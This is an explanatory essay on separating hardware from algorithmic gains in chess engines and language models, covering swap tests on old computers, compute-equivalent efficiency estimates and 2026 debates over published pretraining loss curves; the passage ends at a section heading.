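IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly through speed. It had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chips built only for chess. According to Coding Horror's *Chess*, it examined 200 million positions a second, compared with 50,000 for its earliest forerunner in 1985. A good home computer from 1999 running a modern program could examine about 127,000 a second.

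Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, asked whether better software would have made the special chips unnecessary. To imitate slower machines, he limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, could examine. He concluded that it would have matched Kasparov on an ordinary 486 computer from 1994. A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, he used measured speeds of Stockfish on old processors instead of a general speed rating, which moved the date to 1997. Programs actually written for home computers reached that level in about 2006, so on his figures the special hardware brought the result forward by roughly nine years.

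The exact year is quite uncertain. Hippke lists a 1995 Pentium at 6,200 positions a second, or about 140,000 positions per move at 22.5 seconds a move. With that many, Stockfish 8 rated about 2,980, above Kasparov's 2,860. But ratings from lists of computer games may not match human ones, and Hippke gave the program far more memory than an old machine had. Still, the experiment makes it likely that Deep Blue's chips weren't necessary, and that an ordinary computer of the day, or something close to it, could have beaten Kasparov with software that nobody yet knew how to write.

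Doubling a computer's speed adds far fewer rating points when the computer is already fast. In Hippke's runs, each doubling between 4,300 and 273,000 positions a move added almost 190 points on average. Between 273,000 and 17.5 million the average was 45, and the last doubling added only 14. Grace (2013) collected older estimates in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. In experiments with his program Belle in the 1970s, Ken Thompson found that each extra move of look-ahead added about 200 points for play rated between 1,400 and 2,000. Each extra move takes about six times the speed, so this is roughly 77 points per doubling. Players' rule of thumb for later programs was about 60.

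Grace found that the best programs gained about 50 points a year over four decades and that hardware could account for about half of this, though she called the estimates very noisy. At 60 points per doubling of speed, computers would need to double in speed only every 2.4 years to account for half the gain. They often improved faster than that, which would raise hardware's share. Across all six of her domains, including SAT solving, factoring and Go, gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware, or between a third and a half of the total.

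One jump in Grace's data shows why rating lists can't replace a swap test. Ratings on the Swedish list of chess programs rose sharply at the end of 2008, when its organisers moved to faster computers with four times as many cores and a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Grace could separate the effects of the hardware and the program only because ratings on other lists also jumped then, without a change in hardware.

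Hippke later ran an old program with more computing power in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. In AI training, researchers call this kind of factor a compute-equivalent gain. A good home computer became about eight times as fast over those years, and eight times as much computation raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. Stockfish 13 was rated 379 points above Stockfish 3 on a public rating list, and 631 points above it when different versions of Stockfish played only each other.

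Both gaps compare the programs on equal hardware, so they measure only software progress. Adding the 189 points from hardware gives the total gain, of which hardware's share is 23 to 33 per cent. Hippke put the share at 30 to 50 per cent by dividing 189 by the gaps alone. Counting in doublings gives a similar share of 38 per cent, with three doublings from hardware and five from software. All of these figures come from games of 30 seconds or less, and the split may differ at longer time limits.

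Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, pointed out that a single factor for software progress combines general improvement with adaptation to larger machines. He proposed measuring progress on both old and new computers. In his imaginary example, a new program needs only 1 per cent of the old computer's power to match the old program running on that computer, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new computer's power to match the new program. The software has therefore become 100 times better at the old level of play and 10,000 times better at the new one. The difference is the part of software progress that would have been useless before the bigger computers arrived.

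Christiano also wanted to exclude knowledge that programmers had obtained by using large computers. For example, modern tables of solved endgames fill 140 terabytes and add about 50 points. Stockfish's developers also test changes in thousands of fast games. A program that runs well on a 1997 computer may therefore result from experiments that no one in 1997 could have run.

### Language models on 1990s computers

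Language models are a much more extreme case of this. Yeo (2025) ran small models on old computers under the DOS operating system, and EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* did the same on a Pentium II that cost £119 second-hand. The models have the design of Meta's Llama 2, but Karpathy had trained them at tiny sizes to write simple children's stories. These are the speeds in tokens per second, with the Pentium II figures from EXO Labs and the rest from Yeo:

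| Computer | 260,000 parameters | 15 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 486, 66 MHz (1990s) | 2.1 | did not run |
| Pentium MMX, 200 MHz (1996) | 15 | 0.43 |
| Pentium II, Windows 98 | 39 | 1.0 |
| Pentium III, 667 MHz (2001) | 80 | 2.4 |
| ThinkPad T42 laptop (2004) | 332 | 12 |
| ThinkPad X13 laptop (2020) | 386 | 11 |

EXO Labs also estimated that the Pentium II could run a model with a billion parameters at 0.0093 tokens a second, or nearly two minutes per token. A hundred-word paragraph would take about four hours.

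These demonstrations show that a home computer of the 1990s could run a neural network that writes sentences, but not that anyone could have trained one then. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as producing one, so the Pentium II would process about a third of a token per second when training the 15-million-parameter model. The training stories contain very roughly half a billion tokens, so a single pass through them would take about 46 years. Processing many tokens at once might save a good part of that time. A patient enthusiast could have trained the smallest model, since one pass would take perhaps a year or two.

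But the enthusiast would not have had the stories. Researchers generated them with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to get text simple enough for a very small model to learn from. The small model on the Pentium II therefore depends on the training of those two far larger models. The fastest supercomputer of 2000 could not have come close to training even GPT-3, a predecessor of both.

In *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011) used neural networks to label the grammar and meaning of text. They wrote that most of the technology they needed was ten years old, but that if they had started training their language model on a computer from ten years earlier, the training "would only be nearing completion today". Discovering the method would also have taken many failed runs.

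In *ATTN/11*, the programmer dbrll wrote a one-layer transformer that trains on the PDP-11, a minicomputer introduced in 1970. According to Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026), it learns to reverse a list of digits in about five minutes and fits in 32 kilobytes of memory. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so hardware adequate for this task existed more than forty years before the design did. But a programmer in the 1970s could have reversed the digits with a few lines of ordinary code, and success on such a task would have given nobody a reason to expect that the same design, made millions of times larger, would write essays.

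### Biases in the test

New methods are usually tuned to new machines. The solver MapleSat won a SAT competition in 2019, but on the 1999 computer it solved only 77 of the 200 problems, against 106 for the slightly older Glucose. Fichte and colleagues suspect that strong tuning towards modern hardware is partly why. Hippke likewise guesses that adapting Stockfish to old processors would make it a few times faster on them. Without such adaptation, a swap test understates how useful new ideas could have been on old machines.

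Conversely, running old programs unchanged on new machines can make better hardware look almost worthless. Karpathy's copy of the 1989 network trained more slowly on an A100, a powerful chip for data centres, than on his laptop, because it processed one small image at a time and left most of the chip idle. He thought large batches could make training about 100 times faster, but that would change the training method. In Yeo's table, sixteen years of progress in laptops brought almost no gain, presumably because a DOS program uses one processor core and none of the newer instructions. The SAT solver Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the 1999 computer and 76 on the 2019 one.

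Tests on old machines rarely use only old software, either. Fichte and colleagues had to install a 2019 version of Linux on their Pentium III and compile the solvers with a modern compiler, because they could not obtain old versions of Linux. They also had to choose among solvers that were still available and working, since the source code of one seemed to be lost and another no longer ran on any current system.

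A benchmark is a poor way to compare old and new programs when one of them is too strong for it. Fichte and colleagues rejected a set of problems from the early 1990s because a modern solver finished almost all of them in under a second. Hippke played Stockfish against Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, and Stockfish won all 1,000 games. That result sets a minimum for the gap between the two programs but can't be used to estimate its size.

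Koch and colleagues had a similar difficulty. They say their factors of 9 and 50 considerably underestimate progress in algorithms, because modern programs solve in seconds many problems that the old ones could not solve at all, and without an old time to compare, no one can calculate a speed-up. OpenAI makes a related point about AlexNet in an analysis of training efficiency. When a system first gains some ability, new methods may have reduced the computation needed from "totally infeasible" to merely high, and comparisons that start from that system leave this improvement out.

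## Dividing progress between more computing and better algorithms

A swap test on a leading language model would mean retraining it with methods from a few years earlier, which would cost tens of millions of dollars or more and produce a worse model. Companies have little reason to do that at full size. Researchers therefore estimate how much methods have contributed by comparing existing models, which differ in their chips, training text and techniques. They usually express the answer as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed to reach a fixed result. If an old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 2 × 10²³, the gain is 5.

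The usual model of progress multiplies two quantities:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

Researchers set efficiency at 1 for some starting year. If it has since risen to 20, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using current methods should do about as well as one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP using the starting year's methods.

### Algorithmic progress as a remainder

Economists have long divided growth in a similar way. American output per hour worked doubled between 1909 and 1949, and in 1957 Robert Solow calculated that about an eighth of the rise could have come from workers having more machinery and buildings. He attributed the other seven eighths to technical change, though he had measured only what remained after counting capital. Moses Abramovitz, who had found a similar remainder a year earlier, called it a "measure of our ignorance". Economists now call it the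 Solow residual.

Algorithmic efficiency is also measured as a residual. Researchers know roughly how much compute went into a model and how good the model is, and they credit algorithms with whatever improvement the compute doesn't explain. The residual therefore includes better training text, careful tuning, luck and any mistakes in the compute figures. If outsiders believe a model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP when it took 10²⁶, they will underestimate its makers' efficiency by a factor of three.

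To do the subtraction, researchers also have to convert quality into compute. They generally use a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs, which in a simple form is:

loss = E + k × (effective compute)^(−γ)

E is the floor that no amount of training can push the loss below, because text is partly unpredictable. The constant k depends on the text and the units, and γ sets how fast the loss falls towards E as compute increases. Work by DeepMind in 2022 implies a γ of about 0.15 for ordinary text. At that value, a method that removes 10 per cent of the loss above E has a compute-equivalent gain of (1/0.9)^(1/0.15), or about 2. If γ were 0.10, the same improvement would be a gain of nearly 3. A small improvement in loss is therefore equivalent to a large saving in compute, but the estimate of that saving is sensitive to small errors in the formula.

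### How the majority changes sides

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so each factor's share of progress is its share of the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, which is close to the long-run trend for the largest models, and efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and compute's share is log 4 ÷ log 12 = 0.602 ÷ 1.079, or 56 per cent. If efficiency grows sixfold instead, effective compute grows 24-fold and compute's share falls to 0.602 ÷ 1.380, or 44 per cent. Under this assumption about compute, most progress comes from compute only if efficiency grows less than fourfold a year, and researchers have published estimates both above and below that figure.

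"More compute" also covers two very different things. Robi Rahman, then at the research group Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing a dollar buys in AI chips grows by about 30 per cent a year, a factor of 1.3. To get from there to fourfold growth, companies must have increased what they spend on each run by a factor of 3.1 a year, by using more chips and running them for longer. The three-way split, rounded to whole percentages, looks like this:

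| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share if efficiency grows 3× | Share if efficiency grows 6× |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing per dollar | 1.3× | 11% | 8% |
| More spending per run | 3.1× | 45% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 3× or 6× | 44% | 56% |

If training compute grows fourfold each year, it increases by a factor of 4,096 over six years. Cheaper computing accounts for a factor of about 5, and higher spending for a factor of about 850. People who cite this growth to credit hardware for recent AI are therefore mostly crediting higher spending by investors.

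That could change, since spending cannot grow like this for long. At this rate, a run that cost $100 million would cost $85 billion six years later. If budgets level off, growth in training compute falls back towards the rate at which chips improve, and nearly all of it comes from better tools. The price figure probably also understates what the tools contribute. It covers only the cost of an operation, but a run across a hundred thousand chips also needs fast links between them and would be impossible without those links on any budget.

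### Estimates from the record

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much training compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less, an efficiency gain of 1.7 times a year. This is one of the cleanest measurements of algorithmic progress because the images and the target accuracy stayed the same, so better data played no part. But the figure covers only one task, at a level of accuracy that soon stopped being interesting.

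In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues extended the approach to language models, using more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. The models had not all reached a common target, so the researchers fitted a scaling law with an added term for the date and measured how much extra compute a later date was equivalent to. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. This estimate counts anything that improved with time as efficiency, including the training text. Even so, they concluded that growth in compute had contributed more than algorithms.

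Text prediction leaves out what companies do to a model after pretraining. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. No single benchmark is hard enough for new models and easy enough for old ones, so they placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores and the formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Models tested on both easy and hard benchmarks make it possible to compare a model tested only on easy ones with a model tested only on hard ones. The leading models gained 0.55 units a year on this scale. Efficiency, measured against training compute, grew about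 sixfold a year, twice the earlier figure. This estimate includes improvements in data and post-training.

The scale assumes that capability is a single number, which is only roughly true. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Still, the scale captures progress that loss misses. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, has a capability of 2.09, and GPT-5, released that August, has 2.65. The difference is a year's progress at the usual rate. Yet Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had turned to new post-training methods that weren't yet ready for a run of GPT-4.5's size. If so, algorithms account for more than 100 per cent of the gain, because they also made up for the drop in compute.

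Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a much higher estimate in late 2025. He looked at catch-up, meaning how fast the training compute needed for a capability falls once some model already has it, and estimated that it falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. The main objection is that the result depends heavily on a few inefficient models. Suppose the first team to reach some level used ten times as much compute as it needed. If a more careful team gets there a year later with methods six times as efficient, the compute needed appears to have fallen sixtyfold. Latecomers can also train on the output of the leading models, which reduces the compute they need but wouldn't have helped anyone get there first. The estimate may therefore be a fair guide to how soon followers can copy a capability, but it is a poor measure of how much algorithms improve the most capable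 models.

Prices can be used to estimate algorithmic progress despite the secrecy about training. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked the cost of running models to reach a given score between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that gave the best score for the money, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Sellers may have cut their margins, so the researchers looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can host and which should therefore sell at close to cost. They then used Rahman's figures to divide out the fall in hardware prices. This left a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to algorithms, defined broadly to include better data.

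This figure concerns running a model, so it can't replace a training figure in the formula for effective compute. A company that trains a small model to imitate a large one lowers the running cost but adds to the training cost. The figure is also an average of widely varying rates. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of taking that test fixed, scores improved only about half as fast. The other half of the improvement came with heavier spending on each attempt, which means more compute for running the model, and training figures leave that out.

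The last column of this table gives the share of progress that each training estimate would assign to algorithms if compute grew fourfold a year:

| What the researchers measured | Gain per year | Includes better data | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | No | 28% |
| Compute to predict text equally well, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | Yes | 43% |
| Compute to reach a level on the benchmark scale | About 6× | Yes | 56% |
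| Compute to catch up with an existing model | 16–60× | Yes | 67–75% |

Much of the spread probably comes from what each estimate counts. The figures are lowest when only training procedures count, and they rise as the definition adds data, then everything else including post-training, and then the advantages of following someone else. People who agree on the facts can therefore quote figures as different as 28 and 75 per cent.

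### Better data or better model design

Those estimates all rest on observations of models that other people had trained. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment instead. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe (the network design and training procedure) and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of web text much like GPT-2's training data, to Ultra-FineWeb, a far larger collection filtered by a program trained to recognise useful text. Patel and Han then did a swap test with data in place of hardware, training small models on combinations of recipes and collections, including old recipes with new text and the reverse.

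The study compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and repeated runs to reduce the noise. It couldn't use loss because a model does best on text like its own training text. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 from better data and 3.7 from better recipes. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

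If the two gains multiply, they come to a factor of 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. That is well below the factor of 2.8 a year that Ho and his colleagues found for language models in 2024. The most likely reason is that these training runs were small. GPT-2 took about 200 times as much compute as the largest of them, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take ten million times as much. Some methods save more as training grows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a network design that reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵.

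Patel and Han raise the same objection to their own headline result. They think model research contributed mainly by making large runs possible, because it stopped them from breaking down or running out of memory. Tests on small models can't measure that contribution. Better data may also matter less at large scale. Poor text uses up a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering can even hurt a large model, because it leaves so little text that the model has to train on the same pages dozens of times. For frontier models, then, the split could well be reversed.

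They also report that the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent, because adding the two effects explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same calculation on the four averages from the SAT-solver experiment gives 89 per cent, even though half of the improvement there appeared only when the computer and the solvers both changed. A high percentage is therefore compatible with a large interaction when both factors are new, which is the case that matters most.

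The experiment shows that "algorithms" can cover very different kinds of work, which matters when judging whether tools or ideas drove progress. Selecting and cleaning text is a method of a sort, but it is quite unlike inventing a new network architecture. It also depends on tools, because testing a filter requires training models on the text it keeps.

### The loss curves of 2026

In November 2026 the argument moved from historical averages to a single year. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He wanted AI companies to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. The chart gives log-perplexity, which is pretraining loss calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2, so multiplying by 1.44 converts it to bits.

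According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability these models gave to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then to 47.

The loss fell very unevenly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out how little the loss fell before the change. GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, so nearly all of OpenAI's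 progress in between must have come after pretraining. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

Several explanations could account for the bend, and they divide the credit differently:

- OpenAI found better pretraining methods in 2026, perhaps because AI had begun to speed up its research.
- It trained much larger models.
- It finally put into use methods that its researchers had developed earlier.
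- The measurement changed in some way.

gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, combines the second and third explanations in gw's Shortform (2026). gw recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model of about March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. The model behind GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months later, and outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months. That would have given OpenAI time to fix its problems, apply two years of ordinary research and then scale up a few times on chips it already had. Those chips would have been a compute overhang, meaning computing power not yet used for large pretraining runs. gw calls this the null hypothesis that other accounts have to beat, but doesn't insist that it happened.

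A rough calculation makes gw's reading plausible. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76 in autumn 2026, the loss fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, an average of 0.04 a year. If methods improved steadily at that pace but a fault in large runs delayed their use, the chart would show a flat stretch followed by a steep one, even though research never sped up. Under this reading, both compute and algorithms contributed to the 2026 gains, but much of the algorithmic progress was made in 2024 and 2025.

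Measurement could also explain some of the bend. OpenAI used a fixed, rather small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. One known change is that OpenAI replaced the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, when it made GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text just as well. If the new tokens were 10 per cent longer on this code and OpenAI made no correction, a later model's 0.91 would equal 0.83 on GPT-4's scale. That hidden improvement would roughly double the early rate of progress, making the later rate about three times as fast as the earlier one instead of seven. The tokenizer can't explain the fall after February 2026, however, unless OpenAI changed it again.

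Measured progress also depends on the choice of test text. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) mentions working out how much code to put in the training mix as one of the unglamorous ways pretraining improves. Adding code to the mix would directly lower the loss on a test made of code, whether or not the model got better at anything else.

Converting the curve into effective compute also requires the floor E, which OpenAI has not published. If γ is 0.15 and the curve falls from 0.91 to 0.76, a floor of 0.3 implies that effective compute grew 7-fold, a floor of 0.5 implies 21-fold, and a floor of 0.6 implies 82-fold. If OpenAI's training compute grew 20-fold over the same period, better algorithms would account for almost none of the growth in effective compute with a floor of 0.5, and for a factor of four with a floor of 0.6.

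### Anthropic's answer

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December 2026 with his own company's curve. The shapes of the two curves can be compared but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Anthropic's curve ends with three unreleased models, and that the latest, from November, shows a large drop in loss. This is weak evidence against gw's account, which relies on problems specific to OpenAI, because it is a single drop at one other company and Anthropic may have had a backlog of its own.

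Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high.

The limit of 10²⁶ FLOP that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed within largely supports him. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023. If the compute in leading models had grown fourfold a year since then, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ by the autumn of 2026, or 25 times Anthropic's figure. Growth from 2 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ is only fivefold in three and a half years. Efficiency growing threefold a year would then account for 70 per cent of the gain in effective compute. Even at Hernandez and Brown's rate of 1.7 times a year, algorithms would account for slightly more than half. This comparison starts with one company's model and ends with another's, and it leaves out any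 Claude models that used more than 10²⁶. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, supposes that Claude Fable 5.0 may have used 3 × 10²⁶. Compute would then have grown fifteenfold, and with efficiency growing threefold a year, algorithms would still account for 59 per cent of the gain.

Studies of efficiency rely on public estimates of compute wherever companies publish nothing. Because those estimates have been too high for Anthropic, the studies have tended to credit its compute with gains that came from its methods. This would lower the measured rate of efficiency growth only if the error grew over time. For example, if outsiders were right about a company's compute in 2023 but their estimate for 2026 was four times the true figure, a measured efficiency gain of 3 times a year would really have been 4.8 times. Nesov considered an error of about this size after Anthropic's statement, when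 he worked through what would follow if the Claude Opus 4 models had used a quarter of the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP he had guessed.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar argument and concluded that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June. He also said he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the share of its progress that comes from better algorithms may not be the same at other companies.

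Neither of them dismisses hardware, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The accounting can't show why, because it counts only the computing used in the final training run. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which can take a great deal of computing, and any gains from those experiments are counted as algorithmic progress.

Loss also fails to capture much of what users notice. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used in 2025, the models score 1.77 and 2.51,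 a gap of about sixteen months at the usual rate of progress. Dividing credit by loss would show no progress between them.

The reverse happened in 2026, when the trend in loss bent sharply and the trends in the broader indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they turn extra output tokens into better answers, which might keep a pretraining gain from showing up in an index of finished models. For now, whether progress accelerated in 2026, and how much progress there is to divide between computing and algorithms, depends on which measure one trusts.

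### The missing measurements

The most useful addition would be the one Raschka asked for, a version of the OpenAI chart with training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lie on the same line as the earlier ones, OpenAI moved further along it by using more compute. If they lie below the line, methods or data improved, and the horizontal distance back to the old line is the compute-equivalent gain. For example, if the old line shows that a loss of 0.76 would have required 10²⁸ FLOP, and OpenAI reached it with 5 × 10²⁶, the gain would be a factor of 20.

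For such a chart, OpenAI should report loss per character of text, to remove the effect of the tokenizer, and measure it on ordinary prose as well as on its own code. It should give the number format with the FLOP figures, because an operation on shorter numbers uses fewer resources, and list pretraining and reinforcement learning separately. The company would also have to separate the effects of data and recipes, as Patel and Han did, by training an old recipe on new text and a new recipe on old text at several sizes.

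Even this would not decide between gw's account and an acceleration of research, since both predict that the new models lie below the old line. Telling them apart would require knowing when OpenAI's researchers found each improvement and how much it saved in their tests at the time. If most of the gain comes from improvements found in 2024 and 2025, OpenAI was applying its earlier research in 2026, whereas research itself got faster if most of the gain dates from 2026.

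The companies probably have much of this information. Davidson guesses that they measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and he asks them to publish the results, but they have commercial reasons to refuse. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company let it see internal evidence but kept most of what METR found most informative out of the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, that the material could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it.

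## Why hardware and algorithmic gains often cannot be separated

Even if Anthropic and OpenAI published every figure they have, nobody could always say what share of their progress came from hardware. Splitting effective compute into training compute and algorithmic efficiency makes sense only if either one could have grown without the other, which is often not the case. Some methods save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, and researchers may need big computers to discover them. A method can also outperform others mainly because it suits the chips available.

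### Savings that grow with the size of the run

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind the saving in compute that Ho and his colleagues had measured in language models, about 22,000-fold since 2012. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a working system to see how much worse it gets. They put older components back into a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss.

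| Newer component | What it replaced | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW's separate step sizes | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of the order of tokens | The 2017 encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a rule for each unit's output | GeLU, an older rule | 1.17× |
| Newer schedule for shrinking the training steps | Older schedules | Under 1.05× |

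The savings from these components don't multiply. Four of the newer ones should together have saved a factor of 3.55, but they saved only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit. Changing one component at a time therefore exaggerates each component's contribution.

The complete modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the standard design before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Other researchers estimate further gains of 2 times from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 times from better data and 1.6 times from better tokenizers. Multiplied together, the four gains come to about 76, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

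Training both designs at a range of sizes accounted for much of the shortfall. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, measured with natural logarithms, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Models with these losses are very weak, typically giving the correct token a probability of about 0.5 and 1.2 per cent respectively. But the gap widened as the target became harder, whereas the standard calculation of effective compute assumes a constant gap.

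The standard calculation uses one scaling law for all methods. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a separate one to each design, loss = E + k × C^(−γ), where C is training compute and E is 1.9 for both. For the LSTM, k is 39.7 and γ is 0.067. For the transformer, k is 86.2 and γ is 0.093, so its loss falls faster as compute increases. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute-equivalent gain as a ratio of two power laws, which simplifies to:

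gain = (k_old / k_new)^(1/γ_new) × C^(1 − γ_old/γ_new)

Here C is the compute the old method uses. If both methods had the same γ, the exponent of C would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale. With these values the first factor is about 0.00024 and the exponent is about 0.28. For an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain is 0.00024 × 29,700, or about 7. At 10¹⁸ FLOP it is 0.00024 × 108,000, or about 26. The gain almost quadruples even though neither method has changed.

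Suppose a laboratory moves from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP to a transformer trained with 10¹⁸. According to the fits, an LSTM would need about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match the new model, so effective compute has grown 9,100-fold in LSTM terms. If the laboratory adds the compute first, compute supplies a factor of 100 and the transformer a factor of 91, so the method gets 49 per cent of the credit on a logarithmic scale. If it changes the method first, the transformer supplies a factor of only 15 and compute the remaining 600, so the method gets 30 per cent. (The gain of 91 is larger than the 26 above because here it is the transformer, not the LSTM, that uses 10¹⁸ FLOP.)

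The other change that mattered more at large scale was a new way to divide compute between the size of the model and the amount of training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any added compute for a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that both should grow about equally, roughly 3.2-fold. Following the old advice wasted little compute in small runs and more in large ones.

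Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. The total gain over LSTMs was 3,360-fold. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7 and everything else 2.6. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the total in logarithmic terms. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold over a decade in which they estimate that hardware improved 32-fold. Whether algorithms or hardware improved faster therefore depends on the size of the training run.

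The measured speed of progress also depends on the baseline method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that share the same design but are trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the same illusion in the historical record. If developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only scaled them up, a study with an LSTM baseline would still have reported algorithmic progress every year.

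The figure of 3,360 is uncertain because it extends trends from models with fewer than 30 million parameters across a factor of at least 10,000 in compute. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two values of γ by 25 per cent in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The tuning may also favour the transformer, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. Better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the gap already widened within the small experiments.

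### How general the pattern is

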